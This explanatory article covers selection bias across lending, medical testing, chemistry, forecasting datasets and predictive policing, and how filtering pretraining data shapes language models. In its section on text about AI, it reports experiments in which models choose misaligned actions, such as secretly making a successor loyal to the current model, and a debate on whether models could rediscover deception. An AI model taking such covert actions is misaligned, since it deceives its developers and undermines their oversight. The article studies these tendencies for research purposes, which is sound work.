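The 2025 paper also included a simulation that varied how strongly the unrecorded influences on rating and on liking were related. The standard corrections did about as well as the new method when these influences were unrelated, but had several times its error when the influences were strongly related. The simulation favored the new method, because the simulated data followed the same bell curve that the method assumes.

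### Applicants whom a lender would have refused

Credit analysts use the term reject inference for any method of estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. In the simplest version, a bank trains a model on its borrowers, uses it to fill in outcomes for the rejected applicants, and retrains on everyone. In the loan example, the first model gives the 280 rejected applicants a 12.5% risk of default, so the bank adds 35 estimated defaults to the 90 real ones. That makes 125 defaults among 1,000 applicants, so the second model predicts 12.5% again. This result matches world B, in which the officers choose at random.

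In *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?*, Hand and Henley (1993) concluded that it can't without further information or assumptions about the rejected applicants. Crook and Banasik (2004) tested the standard methods in *Does reject inference really improve the performance of application scoring models?*, using data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone. They treated some of the borrowers as rejected and compared the inferences with what really happened. The methods brought little improvement at best.

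Kozodoi and colleagues had a sample of about 2,000 loans that an online lender granted without scoring the applicants. About 66% of these borrowers defaulted, compared with 39% of those the lender had accepted in the usual way. The lender's selection had reduced the odds of default by a factor of about three, as in the invented example.

Unlike the applicants in that example, these people had different files. Part of the gap therefore comes from selection on recorded features, which a well-built model can account for, so the gap alone doesn't show how inaccurate a model's predictions would be.

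Kozodoi and colleagues used the unscreened loans to test two corrections. The first adds some of the rejected applicants to the training data with inferred outcomes. The second adds rejected applicants to the test set instead, draws their outcomes at random based on their estimated risk, and averages a model's performance over many draws. They estimated that the first correction could raise the return by up to about 2 cents per dollar lent, and the second by up to about 6 cents. These estimates support Zadrozny's argument, made twenty years earlier, that selection is a more serious problem for testing than for training.

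### Patients whom doctors did not test

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades and call it verification bias. It arises when doctors use a cheap test to decide who gets the definitive one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The cheap test is positive for 60 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors send 90% of the patients with a positive result for the definitive test, and 10% of those with a negative result.

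| | Sick, cheap test positive | Sick, cheap test negative | Share of sick patients the cheap test finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Patients with a definitive test | 54 | 4 | 93% |

The cheap test looks much better at finding the disease than it is, and worse at clearing healthy people, with an apparent specificity of 50% instead of the true 90%. If doctors decide who gets the definitive test from the cheap test's result alone, weighting the verified positives by 1/0.9 and the verified negatives by 1/0.1 restores the true figures. This correction fails if doctors also consider how ill a patient looks.

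Schubert and colleagues looked for this second kind of selection in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of acute coronary syndrome. Besides the simulation described earlier, they used real data from the emergency department of an American hospital, where doctors sent some patients for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The data included ECGs from 2,157 patients who had this examination within ten days and from 42,671 who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

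The researchers trained three neural networks on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The AUCs among catheterised patients were between 0.74 and 0.77. Nobody knows which of the untested patients had acute coronary syndrome, so the researchers instead used whether each of them had a major adverse cardiac event in the next 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.38 and 0.48 for that outcome and between 0.39 and 0.44 for death, all worse than chance.

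The two tests used different patients and measured different outcomes. A missed case does not always lead to an adverse event within a month, and such events have other causes. The fall from 0.74 or more to below 0.5 therefore can't all be attributed to the filter.

A second experiment keeps the outcome the same. The researchers trained each model to recognise one form of the syndrome, using data from 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had their arteries examined. They then applied the models to the American patients. The table gives the models' AUCs for adverse events within 30 days.

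| Model trained to recognise | Catheterised patients | Untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.573 | 0.517 |

The filter did little visible harm to the three heart attack models. They learned only from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, yet they ranked untested patients more accurately than catheterised ones. Among untested patients, adverse events followed 2.7% of the ECGs that the blocked-artery model scored in the lowest tenth and 30.5% of those it scored in the highest tenth.

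Unstable angina is a shortage of blood to the heart that causes no detectable muscle damage and can leave the ECG normal. The model for it ranked untested patients in almost the reverse order of their risk. Adverse events followed 34.3% of the ECGs in the lowest tenth of its scores and 5.7% of those in the highest. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to selective testing, which can make a normal ECG look like a sign of danger.

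That explanation fits the results, but the model already scored below chance, at 0.402, among catheterised patients, so about half of its shortfall was present without including anyone untested. The training labels could also explain the shortfall, because they counted heart attacks without unstable angina as negative examples. The model could therefore do well in training by giving low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack, even though people having heart attacks often go on to have adverse events. In line with this, its AUC on test patients from Chongqing was 0.618 for unstable angina but 0.462 for acute coronary syndrome as a whole.

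The researchers tested corrections only in simulation, where 70% of the disease left no trace on the ECG.

| Method (simulated data) | AUC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the ECG signal alone | 0.378 |
| Weights based on everything the doctors used | 0.638 |
| Training only on disease visible in the ECG | 0.638 |

Weights based on the ECG signal failed because they leave out the warning sign that led doctors to test. A hospital could use the third method only if it had recorded that sign. The fourth method needs labels that separate visible from hidden disease. It ranks patients just as well but understates their risk because it leaves out the hidden cases.

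### Using facts about the untested

A hospital may know something about untested patients as a group even if it can't observe their individual outcomes. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) used such knowledge in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* to predict breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those who had one were diagnosed with breast cancer.

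The model gives each woman a risk score r = x·β + z, where x contains seven recorded features and z stands for everything relevant that is missing from the data, such as a lump she has noticed. Her chance of having a mammogram depends on α × r + x·δ, where α measures how closely testing follows risk and δ captures influences on testing unrelated to risk. If the outcome is continuous and z is normally distributed, this is Heckman's model in another form.

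With a yes/no outcome, the data alone may not be enough to find the right values, so the researchers added two constraints:

- The prevalence constraint fixes the overall rate of breast cancer at 2%, a figure from national statistics. Since 3% of the tested half had cancer, the rate among the untested half must be about 1%.
- The expertise constraint says that some features affect testing only through risk. A woman's height, for example, may affect her risk of cancer, but two women at equal risk should be equally likely to have a mammogram whatever their heights.

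The expertise constraint does not cover age, ethnicity, deprivation or genetic risk, all of which could affect access to testing. In simulations, each constraint generally made the estimates more accurate.

Without the first constraint, the model's estimated risk of breast cancer in the real data rose with age and then fell, which contradicts decades of medical evidence. The tested women show the same misleading pattern. Britain invites women for routine screening from the age of 50, so many who were over 40 at the start had a routine mammogram during the ten years. Younger women usually had one only if there was a reason to worry. Selection by risk was therefore stronger among younger women, which made their risk look higher than it was. With the constraint, which kept the overall rate at 2%, the estimated risk increased with age.

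Balachandar and colleagues tested the model on women without a mammogram, using those who came back for a later visit. In the follow-up period, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. The AUC was 0.63, the same as for tested women and similar to that of established breast cancer models.

This check provides evidence about some, but not all, of the people whose outcomes the filter had hidden. Even the lowest-risk fifth had a higher rate than the 1% that the constraint implies for untested women during the first ten years. The women who returned were older by then and may differ from those who did not. The check supports the model's ranking more than its estimates of absolute risk.

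The constraint works only if the assumed cancer rate is accurate. If the true rate among these women were 1.6%, almost none of the untested half would have cancer, and the constraint would push the model to predict cancers that did not exist.

### Reactions that failed, and reactions nobody tried

Chemists rarely publish reactions that fail, so the literature contains few failures. If the training data contain only successes, a model learns to predict success whatever the conditions. Marlin and colleagues describe the same problem with ratings. If people recorded only five-star ratings, a model would predict five stars for everything and make no errors on held-out ratings, even if every unrated item deserved one star.

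For *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Raccuglia and colleagues recovered the missing failures from old laboratory notebooks. They trained a model on these records to predict whether a mixture would form crystals. The conditions it recommended for ingredients it hadn't seen before worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. The study shows that a model trained with failures can be useful, but it doesn't measure how much worse the model would have been without them.

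Notebooks still contain only the experiments that someone decided to run. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia and colleagues (2019) found that 17% of the amines (a family of ingredients) appeared in 79% of the published compounds of one type. They ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions, and found that popular choices were no more likely to succeed than unpopular ones. Models trained on these random experiments made better predictions than models trained on larger sets of experiments that people had chosen.

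The filter that Jia and colleagues studied selects experiments mainly by their features. If an ingredient's popularity is unrelated to success, then a chemist's choice of it carries no information about the outcome, and the main problem is lack of overlap, because the records contain few experiments outside the usual range. Adding experiments can fix this only if they go beyond the usual ingredients.

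### Comparing the damage

The selection ratio from the odds formula puts three of these filters on one scale.

| Filter | Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Odds of cancer among tested women against all women | 1.5 |
| Consumer loans | Odds of default among accepted applicants against all applicants | 1/3 |
| Song ratings | Chance of being on record for a five-star opinion against a two-star opinion | 20 |

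The first two factors include selection on recorded features, and the first uses national statistics for the overall rate. The ECG study has no entry because nobody measured how many untested patients had the disease.

A large factor did not always distort the ranking much. The filter on songs was by far the strongest of the three, yet an uncorrected model still ranked random songs with an AUC of about 0.68, and the best correction added only about 0.03. In the mammogram data, the overall factor was small but varied with age, so the model learned the wrong relation between age and cancer. The odds formula predicts this kind of error when the selection ratio differs between groups.

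The filter may therefore matter little to a user who needs only a ranking, as with the heart attack models and the recommendations of coats and videos. A lender setting an interest rate also needs the right level of risk. Estimated levels can also stay accurate despite the filter, as in the Slovenian survey, where nobody with inside knowledge did the selecting.

The corrections that helped most used information from outside the filtered data. Using 4,000 random ratings cut the error in the song study by 41%, and a single national statistic corrected the age trend for breast cancer. Methods that used only the filtered records usually raised AUC by a point or two, or not at all. A lender could get the equivalent of the random ratings by making a few hundred loans to applicants it would normally reject. Many of these loans would end in default, so collecting this information would cost the lender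 money.

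## What does filtering text do to a language model?

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The features x are the text so far, and the outcome y is the next token. Developers rarely train on everything they collect. They filter out whole documents that look badly written, abusive or dangerous. Whether a document is kept therefore depends partly on its later tokens, which are outcomes the model has to predict.

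### How a filter tilts the next word

Suppose that on the unfiltered web, half of the replies to a certain kind of forum post are helpful and half are insulting. A filter keeps 90% of the documents with a helpful reply and 10% of those with an insulting one. Out of 1,000 such documents, it keeps 450 with helpful replies and 50 with insulting ones, so the model learns to assign a 90% probability to a helpful reply. Filtering has multiplied the odds of a helpful reply by the selection ratio in the odds formula, 0.9 / 0.1, raising them from 1 to 9.

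The same thing happens one word at a time. Let s(x) be the share of documents kept among all those that begin with the text x, and let xw be that text followed by the word w. In the filtered data, the probability that w comes next is

q(w | x) = p(w | x) × s(xw) / s(x).

Filtering makes a word rarer after a passage x if documents that continue x with that word are more likely to be dropped than other documents containing x. This effect is strongest when the document could still be either kept or dropped. Once a page is plainly a cake recipe, hardly any next word changes its chance of being kept, so the model learns close to the ordinary word frequencies.

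A filter can have this effect even if it ignores the words on the page. Suppose a developer drops every page from one website, and the training text doesn't include web addresses. Pages from that site may continue differently from pages elsewhere that begin the same way. If they do, selection depends on the continuation through the address, which is unrecorded, like the loan officer's impression of an applicant. If each document began with its address, this would be selection on a feature, and the remaining problem would be a lack of overlap, because the training data would have no pages from that site.

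### Filters in use

The most common filters aim to improve quality by removing duplicates, garbled pages and text that a classifier rates as poor. Strict filtering leaves less text, but the gain in quality can outweigh the loss. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues) found that training for up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset could produce a better model than training for one pass over the ten times larger dataset it came from.

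Filtering for toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language, is also common. Filters for hazardous knowledge are newer. Several developers say they use them, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none had published precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore usually know that a filter exists but don't know s(x).

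### Removing hazardous knowledge

In a public experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to train a model that lacked knowledge useful for making biological weapons. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts. Their filter flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version drops all flagged documents. A weaker version passes some of them to a classifier and keeps those it classifies as harmless.

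The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more instructive and specialised material. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The weaker filter was identical in the first stage but removed only 4.96% in the second. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same amount.

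| | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, choosing among four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous knowledge, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a test of 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the strong filter, the models did no better than guessing (25%) on the hazardous questions when they couldn't compare the answers with each other. Their higher scores on the ordinary multiple-choice version may come partly from test-taking tricks. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but some shortcuts may remain.

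The general scores hardly changed, even though the term list was imprecise. In a test on a mixture of scientific papers and web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged contained the target knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same experiments, concludes that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. The evidence for this comes only from standard tests, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that such tests don't cover.

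The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers trained the finished models further on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject, but the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. An alternative safeguard, which suppresses the knowledge after a model has learned it, wore off after a small amount of such training. The filtered models could still use the information when it was given to them, and did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included a summary of a paper containing the answer.

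The strong filter is also an extreme case of the tilt. It keeps documents with one listed term but removes those with two. Weighting the remaining documents therefore cannot recover how often authors who use one listed term go on to use another, because no examples remain.

### Removing or adding toxic text

A model trained on little abusive text should write less of it, but may also be worse at recognising it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding text instead of removing it. They trained small models, with about one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for its abusive posts. 4chan's share ranged from zero to 25%.

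As the share of 4chan text in the training data grew, the models got better at detecting toxicity. Up to a share of 20%, they also wrote more toxic text. The researchers then applied several methods for making the models' output less toxic. The table shows the average toxicity of the models' text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 49.5 |
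| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding the directions in a model's internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, and pushing the activity away from the toxic side as the model generates text. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can target it without disturbing much else. They found that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan text than from that of a model trained without it.

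Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained with 4chan text, and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. Weak steering is better evidence for the method, since it cut toxicity by two-thirds and barely changed the loss. However, the models were small, and 4chan is more extreme than most of what a web filter removes. The models trained with 4chan text also had more training text in total. Evidence from actual filtering is still consistent with these results. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Longpre and others in which removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

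### Text about AI

Web text also contains many descriptions of AI systems, much of it about systems that lie or seize power. A model asked to write as an AI assistant may draw on these descriptions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and varied only the text about AI. One filter removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, which made up 9.30% of the main training data. For other models, they kept all the text and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly.

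They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, such as training a successor to follow its developers' goals or secretly making it loyal to the current model. The first column of the table covers scenarios like those in the artificial documents, and the second covers scenarios from textbooks, for which the researchers wrote no documents.

| Training text | Bad action chosen, matching scenarios | Bad action chosen, textbook scenarios |
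|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

On the matching scenarios, the filter multiplied the odds of the bad action by about 0.55, while adding good examples multiplied them by about 0.12. A plausible reason is that a filter can only remove text that people have already written. The researchers added about 2,800 documents for each scenario, which is probably far more than the web contains about most of them.

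These differences shrank after the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but they didn't disappear. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. The model trained on bad examples chose it less often than the unfiltered one. As with 4chan text, it may be easier to train a model out of behaviour that its earlier training data showed clearly. All these figures come from choices between two written answers, so they measure what the models predict an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the models would do during a long task.

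O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well against precise facts found in a small share of documents, but poorly against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The results on toxicity fit this, but the results on AI fit only partly, because filtering did change a tendency, though less than adding text did.

### When the filtered distribution is the one the developer wants

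The bank in the loan example needs the default rate among all applicants, so the bias in its records is an error. But a chatbot developer doesn't want to reproduce the web's rate of insults. If the filter makes 90% of the replies helpful, it has moved the model towards the intended behaviour. The raw web isn't the deployment distribution either, since people's requests to an assistant don't look much like a random web page.

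Even an unfiltered crawl of the web has gaps. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that Reuters, the Associated Press and other leading news sources have barred Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, from copying their pages. So calling a model "unfiltered" means only that its training data did not go through one particular filter.

The impossibility result matters again when a task concerns the text that the filter removed. Suppose a forum's owner asks the model how often posts of a certain kind attract insults. The true rate is 50%, but the rate in the model's training data is 10%. A moderation tool has to recognise insults, including unusual ones that the model may never have seen. A model that screens biology papers for dangerous content needs some information about what that content looks like. As with the bank's loans,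 testing the model on filtered held-out text won't reveal these weaknesses.

Developers have an advantage over the bank because they wrote the filter and had access to the documents it dropped. They can calculate s(x) from a random sample of raw text, or keep such a sample for testing. Someone who has only the finished model, or only the filtered text, can't do either.

### Can a model infer what the filter removed?

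The filtered forum data could come from two different webs. In one, half of the replies are insulting and the filter drops most of them. In the other, only 10% are insulting and the filter keeps half of all documents at random. Both webs leave 450 helpful replies and 50 insulting ones out of 1,000 documents, so, as with loan worlds A and B, even a more capable model can't tell them apart from the filtered data.

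Text that the filter doesn't catch can help a model choose between explanations that fit the filtered data equally well. For example, the *Deep Ignorance* paper explains the two-term rule and prints 100 of the listed terms, so a later model that trains on the paper can learn what kind of document is missing. A reply that quotes a deleted post, or a review that summarises a book the filter dropped, can also reveal part of what was removed.

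A conspicuous gap can also suggest that text was filtered. If thousands of documents contain one listed term and none contains two, a model might infer that a filter was probably used, because other technical terms usually appear in clusters. But this assumes that the listed terms behave like the others, and the gap would still not reveal what the missing documents said.

Participants in an online debate about removing text on deceptive AI disagreed about how much such inferences matter. Sceptics doubted that a model could stay ignorant of deception, since a sufficiently capable one would rediscover it. The proposal's defender replied that a model can know that deception exists without being inclined to deceive, but that training on many statements that AI systems deceive might strengthen the inclination. The defender said the aim was therefore not to keep models ignorant, and compared the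 filtering to training a model on more mathematics than code, which does not amount to hiding code. One sceptic largely accepted this for present models, but thought it mattered little whether systems less intelligent than people deceive.

The two sides make different claims, and the theorem fully covers neither. Facts about the world constrain each other, so a model that knows enough chemistry may work out a chemical fact that no surviving document states. It may rediscover a strategy such as deception in a similar way. The theorem shows only that a model can't use the surviving text alone to recover how common the removed text was. The defender's claim about inclinations is empirical, and the drop from 45% to 31% in Tice and colleagues' experiment supports it for models of that size. None of these experiments tested whether a much more capable model would reason its way back to the old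 behaviour. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't recover the missing biology, but even the unfiltered one got fewer than half of the general knowledge questions right, so this result is weak evidence about stronger models.

Others in these discussions worried that successful filtering would produce a model that has read little about the risks of AI, and so would be a poor assistant for safety research and adviser to policymakers. This is a reason to add good examples rather than remove bad ones, and adding also worked better in the experiments.

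### Training on a model's own selected outputs

The filtering described so far happens once. Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, after people or programs have picked out the better examples. If each round of selection favors the same kind of text, the effect compounds.

Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer equally often, and the selection keeps 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. A second model trained on the survivors gives the preferred kind with odds of 9 to 1. If the same selection then acts on the second model's answers, the odds for a third model are 81 to 1, and for a fourth 729 to 1. After n rounds,

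odds = original odds × (selection ratio)ⁿ.

A weak preference compounds over repeated rounds of selection. If two kinds of text start out equally common and each round keeps 55% of one and 45% of the other, the first is about 7.4 times as common after ten rounds. Someone who sees only the final model can't tell whether the imbalance came from one strict selection, ten mild ones or an uneven starting mix.

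*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) studies this process mathematically, using the example of image generators that offer several versions of a picture. Users post their favourites online, and later models are trained on them. The paper proves that repeated training on such data maximises the expected value of whatever score guides the users' choices, so the selection acts as a training goal even if nobody intended one. This is good if the score reflects what people want from the model, but if users merely like bright colours, later pictures will get brighter.

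Mixing in fresh data from the original source limits the drift. In the 90% and 10% example, suppose half of each new training set is original text, in which the two kinds are equally common. The preferred kind then rises to 70% in the first round and 72.7% in the second, and settles at about 73%. The 2024 paper also gives results on the stability of the process when every round includes some real data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reviews experiments in which fresh real data reduced the decline in quality that repeated training on generated data can cause. The fresh data must not have been through the same selection, which gets harder to ensure as selected model output makes up more of the web.

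### Forecasting questions that settle early

Language models also learn to forecast events by training on questions whose answers are already known, which filters out questions that haven't been settled yet. A question such as "Will X happen before 2030?" can be settled as "yes" on the day X happens, but it usually can't be settled as "no" until 2030.

Suppose someone writes 1,000 questions of this form in 2024, and the answer to 300 of them will eventually be "yes". By 2026, 100 of those 300 events have happened, and five other questions have been settled as "no" because the event has become impossible. If a developer collects the 105 settled questions, 95% of the answers are "yes", against a true rate of 30%. Among the 895 questions still open, where a forecast would be useful, only 200 (22%) will end in "yes".

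*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be "yes", because in 2035 the visitor couldn't yet know that it was "no". The bias can also favor "no". In 2025, the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 had a known answer only because she had died before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

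Paleka and colleagues found such questions in published test sets. In a 2024 dataset by Halawi and others, at least 3.8% of the questions had settled early enough to give away the answer, including one that asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, the share was at least 10%. Training on such data can do more harm than these small shares suggest, because a model can read the deadline in each question and could learn that distant deadlines mean "yes". It would then be most wrong about long-range questions.

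The bias also distorts judgements of accurate forecasters. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. When he scored only the events settled so far, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. He then examined 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 35 had deadlines after he collected the data, but including them raised the rate at which events occurred, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

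Unlike the bank, an analyst can remove this bias using the existing records, because each question states its deadline. Lehmann's remedy is to keep only questions whose deadlines have passed, including those that settled before then. Paleka and colleagues' more general rule is to use a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) also excludes 35 events to avoid this bias. It warns that grouping questions by how long they actually took to settle brings the bias back, because the quick group fills up with events that happened sooner than expected.

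Later datasets differ in how well they follow this advice. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses questions that all settle 7, 30 or 90 days after they are asked, whatever the answer, and 35% of the answers are "yes". *WorldReasoner* (2026) gathers its 345 questions as they settle, which is safe only if the pool contains no questions with later deadlines. When deadlines are short, the usual answer can be "no". *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) found this for questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months; such institutions move slowly. A model trained on questions that settled early would probably predict "yes".

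Respecting deadlines doesn't help when the questions come from news reports, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of yes/no questions written from news articles. Even simple classifiers answered more than 80% of them correctly by exploiting such patterns. One question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, something nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

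Chandak and colleagues avoid yes/no questions. They had a language model write roughly 745,000 questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, from 248,000 news articles. They kept 52,183 after removing questions that the article didn't clearly settle, questions that gave away the answer, and several other kinds. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on these questions forecast about as well as much larger commercial models, both on later news questions and on a test set made by others.

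This is good evidence that models can learn to forecast from news. But a question about who will be confirmed presupposes that somebody will be, and its writer knew that somebody was. The training set has few examples in which the vote is postponed and the right answer is "nobody", so the model gets little practice at judging whether an expected event will happen.

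## What happens after deployment, when the model decides which outcomes are seen?

Once a bank uses a model to approve loans, the model also determines which applicants' outcomes appear in the bank's next training set. The bank can discover an error when an approved borrower defaults, but not when the model rejects someone who would have repaid, so errors of the second kind persist.

Suppose the bank replaces its loan officers with a rule that accepts everyone whose predicted default rate is below 15%. The 1,000 applicants in the running example have a predicted rate of 12.5%, so the bank accepts them all and soon finds that 30% default. Another 1,000 applicants are freelancers, whose files are also identical to one another, and 100 of them would default. The officers had favoured the most confident freelancers, who were the worst risks, and had accepted 30% of those who would repay and 90%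 of those who would default.

| | Original applicants | Freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 30% | 10% |
| Loans the officers made | 720 | 360 |
| Defaults on these loans | 90 | 90 |
| Predicted default rate | 12.5% | 25% |
| Decision under the 15% rule | accept all | reject all |
| Default rate the bank then observes | 30% | none |

When the bank retrains the model on its new loans, the prediction for the original applicants rises to 30% and the rule correctly rejects them. The freelancers get no loans, so the bank gets no data that could correct its 25% prediction for them. The only mistakes the bank discovers are loans it should not have made. If managers respond by lowering the cutoff, more groups disappear from the data.

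This can happen even if the early loans were a fair sample. Suppose a bank makes 20 loans to each of many groups with a true default rate of 10%. By chance, about 32% of these groups will have three or more defaults, which puts them at or above the cutoff, so the bank will stop lending to them. Among groups with a true rate of 20%, about 21% will look safe enough to accept, but further loans will reveal the mistake. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a model can collect too few cases where it wrongly predicts a bad outcome, and never correct itself despite continual feedback. The paper also notes a common belief that the main trouble with such data is an excess of good outcomes.

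### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call this one-sided feedback, or the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 1992 and 2000. They imagined someone in a packing plant learning to recognise bad apples by their appearance. The only way to check an apple is to taste it, and a tasted apple can't be sold. A bank looking for fraudulent payments has the same problem, because it must investigate a payment to find out quickly whether it was genuine.

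*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) distinguishes one-sided feedback from the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler choosing among slot machines sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. A lender that accepts an applicant learns the result of both possible decisions, because repayment or default also shows whether rejection would have been better. If the lender rejects the applicant, it doesn't find out whether that was a mistake.

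Bandit methods still work if the lender scores each decision relative to rejection, so that rejecting always scores zero and accepting scores plus or minus one. According to *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (2019), a bandit method whose regret (its extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight) is at most R can be converted into a lending method whose regret is at most 2R.

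The price of one-sided feedback can be calculated. Take a learner that sees every outcome and makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections. Now hide the outcomes of rejected cases, but accept each case the learner would reject with a small probability p. Over T cases, this adds at most pT wrong acceptances on average. The learner discovers a wrong rejection only after about 1/p of them, so it makes up to M₋/p. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which gives a total of

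M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

*Apple Tasting* (2023) reports a bound on the number of mistakes made by Helmbold and colleagues' method. If M₊ and M₋, the limits on false positives and false negatives under full feedback, are both 10, a learner with full feedback makes at most 20 mistakes. With one-sided feedback over 10,000 cases, the bound is about 642, and the learner should accept about 3% of the cases it would otherwise reject. Over a million cases, the bound rises to about 6,335. The bound grows with the number of cases, but the error rate it allows falls towards zero.

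The bound assumes that a learner with full feedback eventually stops making mistakes. This is more plausible for apples whose appearance determines their quality than for loans, where people with identical files behave differently. A learner can also need feedback more often in practice than the theory suggests. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) used one of Helmbold and colleagues' algorithms to decide when a learner should consult an expert. When some kinds of action were much rarer than others, the learner had to consult the expert more often than the algorithm prescribed.

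### Predictive policing

The best-known case is software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol. Officers find more drug offences where they patrol more, so the records partly reflect past patrols. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran a published version of one such algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread widely across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police mainly to areas where they had already made many arrests, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

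In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign and colleagues modelled how patrols add to the records that guide later patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records start with six offences in one and four in the other. Each day, one patrol goes to a district chosen at random in proportion to its recorded offences, and any offence it finds is added to the records. Each district's share of patrols eventually settles, but the shares don't tend towards 50%. The district that started with six offences has a 75% chance of getting more than half the patrols in the long run. If one district has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets almost all the patrols.

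Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop in predictive policing but do not remove it. Their remedy is to leave some of the offences that patrols find out of the training data. The more likely a patrol was to be sent to a district, the more likely an offence found there is to be left out. Each district's share of patrols then approaches its true share of crime. The police can work out these probabilities because they know how they assigned the patrols.

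### When people react to the model

Borrowers may also change their behaviour in response to a model, for example by paying off a credit card to raise their score. Researchers use the term performative prediction when a model changes the population it predicts. A model is stable if it is the best one for the population that results from its own use. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the population reacts weakly enough, but they assumed that the developer sees every outcome.

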